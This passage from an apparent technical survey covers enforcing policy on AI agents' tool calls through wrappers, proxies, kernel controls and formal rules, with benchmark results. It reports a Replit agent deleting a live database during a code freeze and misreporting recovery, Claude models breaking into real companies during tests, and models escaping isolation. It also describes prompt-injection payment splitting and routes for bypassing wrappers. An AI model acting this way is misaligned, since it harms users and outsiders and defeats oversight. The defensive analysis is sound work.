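The safety prompt worked mainly by getting models to use no tools. When a model did use one, it was almost as likely to make a forbidden call as it was without the prompt. Avoiding tools is still a large benefit when the request is harmful, but an email assistant needs them to do its job.

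A safety prompt can also increase divergence. DeepSeek diverged in 4% of runs under the neutral prompt and 7% under the safety prompt, even though it made fewer forbidden calls overall. Under the safety prompt, it refused more often in text but sometimes still made the call. An operator who read only the replies would overestimate the improvement.

Safety prompts had the same partial benefit in other tests. In the matched requests from Gupta and colleagues, a safety prompt cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Nawal and colleagues put warnings in both the system prompt and the tool's description. The average rate of tool calls on harmful requests across six models fell from 57.4% to 43.2%, though it rose slightly for one model.

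Training can reduce harmful tool calls further, at least in some models. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests answered with plain refusals and 80 ordinary requests answered normally, with no tool calls in any example. The share of new harmful requests that led to a tool call still fell from 89.9% to 28.4% in Mistral-Nemo, from 84.5% to 29.7% in Hermes-3 and from 70.3% to 50.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. All three models continued to use the tool on at least 94% of harmless requests. Learning to refuse in text can therefore carry over to tool calls, which would be hard to explain if the two behaviors were entirely separate.

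The same training caused serious problems in other models. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and a third produced tool calls repeatedly, which raised its call rate on harmful requests to 99%. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but used the tool on only 80.7% of harmless requests. Each model was trained only once, with the same recipe, so better tuning might avoid some of these failures.

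Cartagena and Teixeira propose training models directly on their tool calls, using the code that identifies forbidden calls to provide the reward. None of these studies has tested this. It would give developers a training signal for actions as well as words, but it requires a rule that can recognise a forbidden call. An operator with such a rule can also place it in front of the tool, where it will block the call regardless of what the model has learned.

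## Tools that no policy wrapper guards

A rule in front of a tool can stop only the calls that pass through the rule. The assistant's daily cap on transfers holds only while every transfer goes through the program that keeps the running total. If the assistant can also run commands on the machine where the software stores the bank password, an attacker could get it to use that password to contact the bank directly and bypass the cap.

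### A check that every call has to pass

Policy wrappers descend from the *reference monitor*, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described. The report came from a panel advising the US Air Force, which studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer, assuming that some of them might be hostile and could write their own programs. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

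Any program that is allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions. Anderson gives the example of a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The operating system handled input and output for those programs with the memory check switched off, so users were only as safe as the operating system. The operating system and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

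A language model can't meet these conditions either, because nobody can test its behaviour on every input and text from an attacker can change what it does. But a wrapper that adds up the day's transfers might take a few dozen lines of code, which a programmer can check case by case. Anderson doubted that hiring attackers could prove a system secure. They had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

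Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles that security courses still teach (e.g. Levchenko, *Principles*, lecture slides, 2017). One of them, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they are skeptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An assistant that checked the user's permission only once each morning would keep sending emails for the rest of the day after the user revoked it.

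Under *least privilege*, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation makes sure the cap applies to every transfer, and least privilege limits the damage if one gets past it.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

An assistant that a stranger's email can steer is a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

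Hardy points out that the compiler's code was originally correct and became wrong only when the compiler got the extra permission. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, new ones could appear at any time, and some users might have had a good reason to write to that directory. He traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to state which it was using for a given file.

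The email assistant has the same problem. The software sends the bank the same credential whether the user or a line in a stranger's email prompts a transfer, so the bank can't tell the two apart. This case is worse because the compiler stored the user's file name separately from the name of its own statistics file, while a model receives its instructions and the stranger's text in one context.

Lowering the judge's miss rate gives strangers fewer chances to steer the agent, but it doesn't limit the damage from each miss, which depends on the agent's credentials. In the earlier example of a service with a million calls a day, the judge let five harmful calls through. If those were all transfers and a wrapper limited each one to $500, they could cost at most $2,500 a day. If each could empty an account holding $12,000, they could cost $60,000. The damage could be far greater if the operator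 had given the agent the application's own credentials, which work for every customer. A single missed email might then expose all the customers' bank statements, and halving the miss rate would only delay this.

Hardy's remedy was a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. An assistant could work similarly. The user would tap the plumber's invoice in the app, the software would issue a one-time permission to pay $180 to that account, and `transfer` would refuse any call without such a permission. A stranger's email might still get the model to propose another payment, but the model would have no permission for that payment. The drawback is that the user has to approve each payment outside the chat, which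 makes the assistant less useful.

### How a tool ends up unwrapped

A tool is *unwrapped* if the agent can reach it by any route where no policy wrapper allows or blocks the call. Even a tool with an excellent wrapper is unwrapped if the agent can bypass that wrapper.

A tool can be unguarded because nobody wrote code to check its calls. For example, the developer connects a `transfer` tool to the bank, and the software runs whatever call the model proposes. Yuan and colleagues, who built AEGIS, describe most current agent software as working roughly this way.

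Without a policy wrapper, a limit on what a tool can do exists only as a sentence in the prompt. If an operator tells the model never to send more than $500 a day, no program adds up the transfers to enforce that limit, though the operator may come to think of the sentence as a cap.

The wrapper guards `transfer`, but the assistant could move the money without calling that tool. It could use its *shell*, a tool that runs any command on the computer. It could also contact the bank from code it writes, or hand the job to another agent whose tools have no wrapper.

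**Someone adds a tool later.** Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agent software retrieve a server's list of tools while the agent is running. Suppose the bank's server starts offering `schedule_transfer`. A wrapper with a list of forbidden calls will allow it, because nobody has put it on the list, while a wrapper with a list of permitted calls will block it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what is permitted, which they call *fail-safe defaults*. People quickly notice a mistake in that kind of list because it tends to block something legitimate, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden calls tends to let something through and may go unnoticed.

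Agent frameworks often let developers attach a *hook*, code that runs before each tool call. But an agent can act without making what the framework counts as a tool call. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, give the example of Aider, a coding assistant that takes its file edits from the model's written reply. A hook on tool calls never runs for those edits.

### Fifteen routes and eight arrangements

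Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight ways of arranging the controls, then worked out which routes each arrangement checks. Several of the arrangements use a *gateway*, a program between the agent software and the servers that provide its tools. Another puts the control in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which programs rely on to open files and network connections. The table gives counts from their matrix of routes and arrangements.

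| Arrangement | Checked | Blocked by other means | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Same, with other network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Agent software's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
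| Rule engine inside the agent software | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Control in the kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five routes bypass every arrangement except the one in the kernel: background processes that keep running after the call that started them, file and network operations that a tool performs directly, requests passed through another program on the same machine, jobs left with a scheduler, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. For example, if the assistant starts a small program in the background, a wrapper can check the launch command but not what the program does an hour later.

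A control in the kernel covers the most routes but has the least information about each one. It can detect that a process opened a file or connected to an address, but not which tool or conversation was responsible or what the message contained. It could detect that the assistant had contacted the bank, but not whether the payment was for $180 or $5,000, so an operator couldn't enforce the cap there.

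Toyoda and colleagues then tested the eight arrangements on real agent software, with controls that included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. They used a fixed set of 15 actions: seven tool calls and eight direct actions, such as writing a file, starting a process, opening a network connection or reading credentials. Software replayed the same actions each time without a language model, so differences between runs couldn't come from a model's choices. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. If an action took effect and the log contained no decision about it, the action had bypassed the control.

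Together, the agent software's permission system and Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight direct actions. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, checked seven of the direct actions and stopped one of them, but missed the eighth and all seven tool calls. A kernel control could in principle have checked the tool calls, but ActPlane has no hook that covers them. On these figures, running all three controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, and the researchers recommend combining controls from different layers.

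They also conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds information to inspect but no coverage. This is true of the five routes that bypass all such controls, but not in general. In their own matrix, blocking outside network connections closes a route that the agent software's permission system leaves open, so an operator would gain coverage by using both.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the matrix rests on analysis. The researchers drew up the list of routes in discussion with two AI models and can't guarantee that it is complete. "Checked" means only that the control had an opportunity to decide, so a control that approves everything would get full marks. The measurements still give operators a count of the actions that took effect without the control making any decision, which product descriptions usually don't include. Gateways were the largest group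 of products the researchers classified, and a gateway on its own checks the fewest routes of any control in the table.

For the email assistant, removing routes is probably better than guarding them. It reads mail and pays bills, so it doesn't need a shell or the ability to run code it has written. Removing both, and limiting its network access to the wrapper, eliminates most of the 15 routes. A coding agent can't work without a shell so easily, so complete mediation is much harder to achieve for it.

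### Hiding tools instead of forbidding them

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tests how much protection an operator gets from writing the rule in the prompt, compared with using a *proxy*, a gateway that removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and analytics, and wrote 200 tasks that push an agent toward a tool outside its role. For example, an analytics agent might be asked to issue a refund. Each model chose from 71 to 182 tools.

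Uppala ran every task under three conditions. The model received all the tools with no guidance, all the tools with a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, or only the permitted tools. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorised tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy hides the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
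| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Models in the "no guidance" column hadn't been told which tools were off limits, so choosing the most relevant tool was a natural response, not disobedience. The paper's abstract reports this range for models "even when explicitly instructed not to", but its results table gives it for models with no instructions. The allowlist column is the one that tests a prompt as access control. The prompt helped every model, but the benefit varied greatly. An operator who tested the prompt on Llama and then switched to Qwen would have gone from 4% to 37% with the same wording.

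Even those figures may be too high for ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool every time, even when they would otherwise have declined the request. In a second experiment, he made tool calls optional and gave the models 100 requests that they couldn't fulfil with their permitted tools. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku called no tool on 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's result suggests that forced choice caused many of its earlier violations. But Haiku also completed fewer than 20% of the legitimate requests in every condition, so its result may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools.

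All three models are small or belong to a developer's cheaper range, and Uppala tried only one wording of the allowlist, so a stronger model with a better prompt might do better than 4%. But the argument for the proxy doesn't depend on the exact rate, because an operator can't know a new model's rate in advance.

The proxy's 0% follows from its design, because a model can't choose a tool from a list that doesn't contain it. A model could still guess a hidden tool's name or copy it from an attacker's text, so the proxy checks permission again when a call arrives. In Uppala's test set-up, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the list of tools. He estimates that writing out an allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

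Hiding tools can also affect how an agent handles legitimate requests. Replacing the allowlist with the proxy raised Llama's success rate on these requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, although the proxy never refused a permitted call. On the requests the agents couldn't fulfil, Llama still called a permitted tool 71% of the time. Such pointless calls can do damage even though they are authorised.

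The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the proxy doesn't check. The proxy identifies each agent by a signed token that states the agent's role, so anyone with the signing key can claim any role. It also relies on the labels in the registry, so a payments tool mislabelled as analytics would be available to the analytics agent. The proxy doesn't stop an agent from passing a job to another agent with wider permissions, and it can't stop calls that bypass it. For example, an analytics agent with a shell and the password for the payments service could issue the refund directly. Because the proxy grants access by tool category, an agent allowed to make payments could pay any amount unless another rule limits it.

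### A code freeze in capital letters

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent on Replit, a platform that lets people create software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. No attacker was involved. According to SaaStr, the community for software founders that Lemkin runs, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

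According to SaaStr's account, the agent kept changing code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's platform offered no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's team had also assumed that the agent was working on a development copy of the data, but the app had a single database for development and live use, and the agent had direct access to it. Because neither the freeze nor the separation of data was enforced, nothing blocked the agent's destructive command.

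This account comes mostly from a customer, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central facts. He wrote that the agent had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that restoring it wouldn't work.

Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. According to its documentation, the agent now can't modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. Replit has replaced an instruction with a restriction on access, which holds however badly the agent misreads a request. By design, changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still carry over to the production database when the user publishes an app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. It also warns that an app may be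 using another database that the user connected separately, which the restriction may not protect.

The new arrangement protects the data but doesn't enforce a freeze. Replit also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, but SaaStr doubted this would be enough. To enforce a freeze, the platform must remove the agent's write access until the user restores it.

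### Machines that were meant to be offline

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests required a model to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm running the exercises, knew the machines were online.

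In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and got into its infrastructure through weak passwords and services that required no login. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository's security systems removed it about an hour later.

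Both companies wrongly assumed that the network enforced the boundary stated in the prompt. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that the test environments lacked what Anthropic called standard safeguards.

The sentence in the prompt may have made things worse. It described the network but didn't forbid anything, and the prompt set no limits on where to look for the data. A model that has been told it is offline has some reason to treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise. In two of the four Opus runs, the model wrongly concluded that the testers had included the real company on purpose. A model in *Mind the GAP* made a similar mistake when it left the decision to access controls it assumed were there. But such mistakes don't explain every case,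 because Anthropic also reports that Opus continued an attack after working out that the target was probably real.

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's boundary existed but failed Anderson's condition that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, whereas the machines that Claude used had no mechanism running at all. The second kind of failure is much easier to prevent, but it can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing breaks. According to Reuters, the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only when it started reviewing 141,006 test sessions on July 23. Two of the organisations hadn't known about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

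Attempting a forbidden action before an agent starts can reveal a missing boundary. Before each measurement, guardscope attempts one action that the policy must refuse, and continues only if the control blocks it and logs the refusal. On a machine that is supposed to be offline, the equivalent test is to try connecting to an outside address before the model starts.

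## Rules too weak for the tool they guard

A wrapper can check every call and still let money go to the wrong person. Suppose an assistant can reach the bank only through `transfer`, and a wrapper blocks any transfer above $500. A line in a stranger's email gets the assistant to send $499 ten times. The wrapper allows all ten transfers, a total of $4,990, because each is under the limit. A *weak rule* permits calls its authors meant to forbid, even when the wrapper enforces it as written.

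An operator fixes a missing wrapper by routing the tool's calls through a check, as complete mediation requires, and fixes a weak rule by changing what the check tests, since every call already passes through it. A weak rule is harder to notice than a missing wrapper. Attempting one obviously forbidden payment will show whether a wrapper is running, but it won't expose a weak rule unless the tester happens to pick a payment that the rule wrongly permits. The log won't help much either, because it records wrongly permitted payments as allowed, just like legitimate ones.

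### What a rule can leave out

The simplest rule lists the tools an agent may call. If `transfer` is on the list, the agent can pay any amount to anyone. A stronger rule also checks the arguments, for instance by allowing payments only to accounts the user has approved.

Rules about a tool call's arguments can also have gaps. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules for tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the system allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or dealt with before. In 288 attack runs, it blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In eight of those runs, though, the agent made the injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the rule permits. Stopping those payments would take a rule that ties each payment to something the user asked for.

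A rule can also fail because it checks an argument that the tool doesn't have. Some NOMOS rules for AgentDojo block a call if its `recipient` is unknown. If a messaging tool uses a different name for that argument, the rule never blocks anything. On workplace chat tasks, attacks succeeded through an executed call in 15 of 105 runs. Yu and colleagues then had the compiler compare the arguments each rule reads with those each tool accepts, and substitute a broader rule where they didn't match. After that, none of the 105 attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, which is far too low for an assistant that has to send messages.

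The $499 payments got through because the wrapper checked each call separately. Models sometimes split payments even without an attacker. In the test by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, a model turned a forbidden $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000. A daily running total for each recipient, as in Ray's example, catches split payments to the same recipient. But with a cap of $500 per recipient, an attacker who controls ten accounts can still collect $5,000 a day, so the operator also needs a running total across all recipients.

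Other rules depend on the order of events. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses rules written in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. A LeanGuard rule can require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that it has happened at least once, or that it has stayed true since some earlier event. An operator could let the assistant make a payment only if the user has approved the account and hasn't withdrawn the approval since. The rule has to check the history of that particular account. If it checked only whether the user had ever approved any account, approval for the electricity company would let through a payment to a stranger.

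Agents often make tool calls in the wrong order. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, of which 411 came too early, usually before the agent had identified the customer or read the relevant record.

A wrapper can also approve a payment that breaks the rules by the time it goes out. Suppose the plumber has received nothing today and the model proposes two transfers of $300 in the same turn. If the wrapper checks both before either has run, it adds each to a total of zero and allows both, so $600 goes out despite the $500 cap. LeanGuard avoids this by recording an allowed call before the tool runs, so the second check counts the first $300. If the bank's reply never arrives, the record stays, because the payment may have gone through. This can block a legitimate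 retry until someone finds out whether it did.

The data an argument refers to can also change between approval and execution. For example, a user approves a payment to "the plumber", and another call changes the account number stored under that name before the payment runs. LeanGuard ties each approval to the exact arguments and to a digest of the relevant data, a short code that changes when the data change. Changing the account number therefore invalidates the approval.

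The operator also has to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote checks that *fail open*, meaning the call goes through, so that bugs in the checks wouldn't block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but if the tool acted on a real bank account, anyone who could crash a check could bypass it. LeanGuard *fails closed*, so a crash blocks the call.

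Missing information can open the same gap without a crash. If a rule blocks transfers to accounts on a fraud list and the list hasn't loaded, the software may treat every account as unlisted and allow every transfer. Yu and colleagues point out that when the fact a rule depends on is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a requirement blocks it. Their compiler therefore favours requirements for policies about confirmation and authorisation. The fraud rule would be safer if it required the account to have passed a fraud check.

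The assistant's policy on personal data has a different weakness, which is its reliance on a fallible judge. Limiting what the assistant can read may work better than accepting the judge's misses or blocking every outside recipient, because an assistant without access to a medical letter can't leak it.

A rule that relied on the model's own statements would be weaker still, because a line in a stranger's email can cause the model to write that the user has approved a payment. Neither LeanGuard nor NOMOS uses such statements as evidence. NOMOS takes its facts only from the user's messages and from fields in tool results.

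### What a rule can enforce

There are policies that no wrapper can fully enforce, however carefully someone writes the rule. Ray builds on Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor watching a program as it runs can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. The daily cap is a safety property because once the plumber's total for the day passes $500, the run has broken the policy, whatever the assistant does next.

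Ray adapts this to tool calls that nobody can undo. He requires a gate to stop every violation without blocking or altering any call in a run that complies with the policy. If at least one run can comply, such a gate exists exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can keep the records needed to detect a violation. Without the condition about compliant runs, a gate that blocks everything would count as a success.

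A gate that checks actions before execution can't enforce the policy that every payment is eventually confirmed unless it also blocks payments it should allow. The user asked the assistant to pay the plumber and tell him the money is on its way, so the confirmation here is the email that follows the transfer. If the gate blocks the proposed transfer, it may stop a run in which the assistant would have sent the email a moment later, but if it allows the transfer, the assistant may never send the email, and the gate can't get the money back. There is also no definite point at which the policy has been violated, because an assistant that hasn't sent the email by Friday could still send it on Saturday.

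The general proof works the same way. If a policy isn't a safety property, some run breaks it even though, at every stage, the run could still have complied. The gate can base its decisions only on what has happened so far, so it has to allow each call to avoid blocking a run that might still comply. It therefore allows the entire violation. Ray shows that replacing calls with other calls or making random choices doesn't help.

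Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. The rule "Every payment is confirmed within an hour" is violated at a definite moment, when the hour runs out without a confirmation. A gate that can only block calls can't prevent that, because it can't make the assistant write the confirmation email.

An operator can still get most of the benefit by changing the policy or the tool. The wrapper could refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which would leave at most one unconfirmed payment at a time. It could also hold each transfer until the model proposes the email, then release both. Theorists call a monitor with this power an *edit automaton*. Holding transfers works only if payments can wait, and the assistant would have to write to the plumber about a payment that hadn't yet gone out. The simplest fix is probably for the code behind `transfer` to send a standard notice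 after each payment.

The per-recipient cap needs much less, only the counter described earlier for each recipient and day. If the assistant pays forty people today, the wrapper stores forty numbers. The rule must reject negative amounts, because a transfer of minus $200 would lower the counter and allow another $200 in transfers to that recipient.

### Checking rules in advance

A rule that can never block anything gives no protection, and nothing visibly goes wrong to alert its author. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no program can reliably detect such rules. In those languages, whether a set of rules can ever block a call is *undecidable*, which means that no method always finishes and gives the right answer for every set of rules.

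Two counters are enough to make perfect checking impossible, if the rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. An operator might want such counters so that refunds reduce a customer's total. But a short list of instructions using two counters can carry out any computation, so someone could write rules that follow the steps of any chosen program and block a call only if that program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such rules would ever block a call could also tell whether any program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

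This limit applies to checking rules in advance. A wrapper can still enforce such rules one call at a time, because each decision depends only on the current counters. Many rule sets are also easy to check, but an operator who wants checking to work every time has to keep the rule language simple.

In the language Ray proposes, counters only go up, and a rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but never with another counter. The language can express both the daily cap and the revocation of access. A checker can stop counting once a total passes its cap, since all larger totals have the same effect. It can also track just one recipient, because the same rule applies to all of them. The check could take a long time in the worst case, but it always finishes.

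Yu and colleagues measured how often rules have simpler defects. NOMOS has a language model draft rules from a written policy five times, then compares the drafts with the list of tools and their arguments. In τ²-bench, 37% of the drafts for an airline's policy and 13% of those for a shop's had structural defects. One draft barred the shop's agent from using any tool, including the two that identify customers, until it had identified the customer. Others required the airline's agent to get the customer's approval before looking something up.

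These checks mostly compare names, so they take milliseconds, but they test each rule for deadlocks separately. Two rules can each pass and still block each other permanently if each guards the tool that would satisfy the other.

Comparing names also can't reveal a rule that reverses the policy. A phone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task. This kind of replay takes little effort and is worth doing, but it finds rules that block too much, so a rule that blocks too little would pass easily.

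### Where the rules come from

Systems differ in where they get their rules and in whether they need a model while the agent is working. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on generated examples of safe and unsafe calls. The model judges each call before it runs, without written rules. Progent, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues tested alongside NOMOS, uses a model to write rules for each user request and fixed code to apply them.

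| System | Source of the rules | Model at run time | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | People, helped by a model's drafts | None | 57.9%, 5.9% | 53.1%, 12.5% |
| NOMOS | A policy document, through a model | None | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Progent | The user's request, through a model | Writes rules for each task | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
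| StepGuard | Training examples | Judges every call | 25.1%, 1.2% | 89.7%, 90.7% |

Only NOMOS and Progent faced the same test, with the same agent, so the table doesn't rank all four.

LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks, which reach the agent through the user's own messages, from 57.9% to 5.9%. It cut the rate for attacks hidden in other content from 22.3% to 3.8%. Both results come from a read-only set-up, in which agents could look things up but had no permission to change anything. This restriction also prevented most of their legitimate work, and Sankar and colleagues accept that it overstates the protection compared with a policy that permits legitimate changes. The telecom tasks are more informative because few of them require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the agents completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with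 or without LeanGuard.

The proof behind LeanGuard shows that any call it allows satisfies the rules as written, but it can't show that the rules match what their writers intended. In τ²-bench, agents guarded by LeanGuard executed no call that its rules forbid, yet a language model acting as judge flagged 6.5% of runs as breaking the company's policy. When Sankar and colleagues audited the flagged runs, they found that some flags were the judge's mistakes and some involved requirements missing from the formal rules.

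NOMOS did better than Progent because it took its rules from the bank's policy instead of the user's request. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file without naming the account, a rule based on that request can't distinguish the right account from one an attacker has inserted. Twelve of Progent's 16 remaining failures came from two tasks of this kind. NOMOS blocked the attacker's account in those tasks, but it also blocked the legitimate bill, whose account number appeared only in the file. The assistant would have the same trouble with the plumber's invoice if the user had never paid him before.

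StepGuard can allow a new plumber and block a new thief if it can use the context to tell them apart. It takes about 0.6 seconds per call, or 7% of the total time for an AgentDojo task. It did less well on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks. Successful attacks there fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but completed tasks also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. Neither test included attackers who adapted to StepGuard, so its results could be much worse against those who do.

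Zheng and colleagues also went through all of StepGuard's errors on five sets of labelled examples. These included 268 misses.

| Cause of the miss | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Malicious intent not recognised | 19.8% |
| Tool misunderstood or used maliciously | 17.5% |
| Violation of authorisation or privacy | 17.5% |
| Harm spread over several steps | 17.5% |
| Injection that depends on context | 16.4% |
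| Harmful misinformation or other content | 6.7% |
| Other | 4.5% |

Fixed rules could probably catch some of these misses. Violations of authorisation or privacy, and harm spread over several steps, account for 35% of them. A wrapper that stores permissions and earlier calls doesn't have to infer from the text who authorised a call or what happened before it. A model is more useful when the problem is the intent behind a call.

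StepGuard's 307 false blocks also suggest that it lacked firm information about permissions. Of these, 44% were legitimate uses of sensitive tools, and in another 26% the agent had come across something suspicious but handled it safely. It makes sense to use fixed rules for payees and totals and give the judge only what those rules don't settle. This fits Yang's finding that adding a layer of rules to a judge helps more than adding a second judge.

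### What enforcement does to the agent's work

Reddy and colleagues found that stricter rules made an agent more useful on τ²-bench's airline tasks, although people often assume the opposite. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Putting four fixed checks in front of the tools raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with three times as many runs. The benchmark counts a task as failed if the database ends up wrong, so blocking a forbidden cancellation can keep the task from failing.

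Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where the checks blocked something, on which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment. They also wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, and they didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

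Some of the checks were poor. The baggage check was right about only two of the 42 calls it blocked, while the cancellation check was right about all 161. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost all of the gain, but the evidence for this is thin, because removing it from a set of five checks lowered success by only two points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points. Operators should therefore measure each rule separately, because a good overall result can hide a rule that is almost always wrong.

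Extra checks add little if the tool already enforces the policy. In τ²-bench's shop, the tools themselves refuse many forbidden changes. On eight tasks there, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when checks were added. The drop could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it largely to a bug in their rules.

LeanGuard had a small effect on τ²-bench as a whole. When it blocked calls without an explanation, success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also returned the broken rule and a suggestion for how to comply, success was 70.9%, a drop from the original rate that could be due to chance. With explanations, agents also repeated fewer hopeless attempts, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

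Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, also return an explanation when a call fails one of three simple checks. They report that this rescued 19.9% of failed tasks, with a false-block rate of 0.5%. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent platforms in their benchmark.

A judge that blocks aggressively can reduce task success much more. In Ray's run of 949 episodes, the 3-billion-parameter judge that stopped 78% of calls cut task success from 25.4% to 18.0% and successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a more lenient setting stopped 12% of calls and left task success nearly unchanged at 24.3%, but it reduced successful attacks only to 3.2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

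Blocking can also backfire. In Ray's paired runs, some attacks succeeded only when a judge was present. His example of two agents, which uses invented rates, shows why tests without a gate can't predict this. Both agents begin with a call that is harmful one time in ten, and the judge can't tell when. If the call goes through, both do something harmless next. If the gate blocks it, one still does something harmless, but the other makes a new call that is harmful half the time.

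The gate has to block one call from the first agent and two from the second to let nothing harmful through. On average, it also blocks 0.9 legitimate calls per task for the first agent and 1.4 for the second, even though the two behave identically without a gate. An operator can see the difference only by testing each agent with the gate running.

A gate does less damage to legitimate work if its decisions take earlier steps into account. Ray calculated the difference exactly for a two-step model in which a blocked agent can try again. With the risk limited to 5%, the loss from intervening was 0.55 for a gate that used the history of the whole episode and 1.14 for one that applied a fixed threshold at each step.

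### Approval by a person

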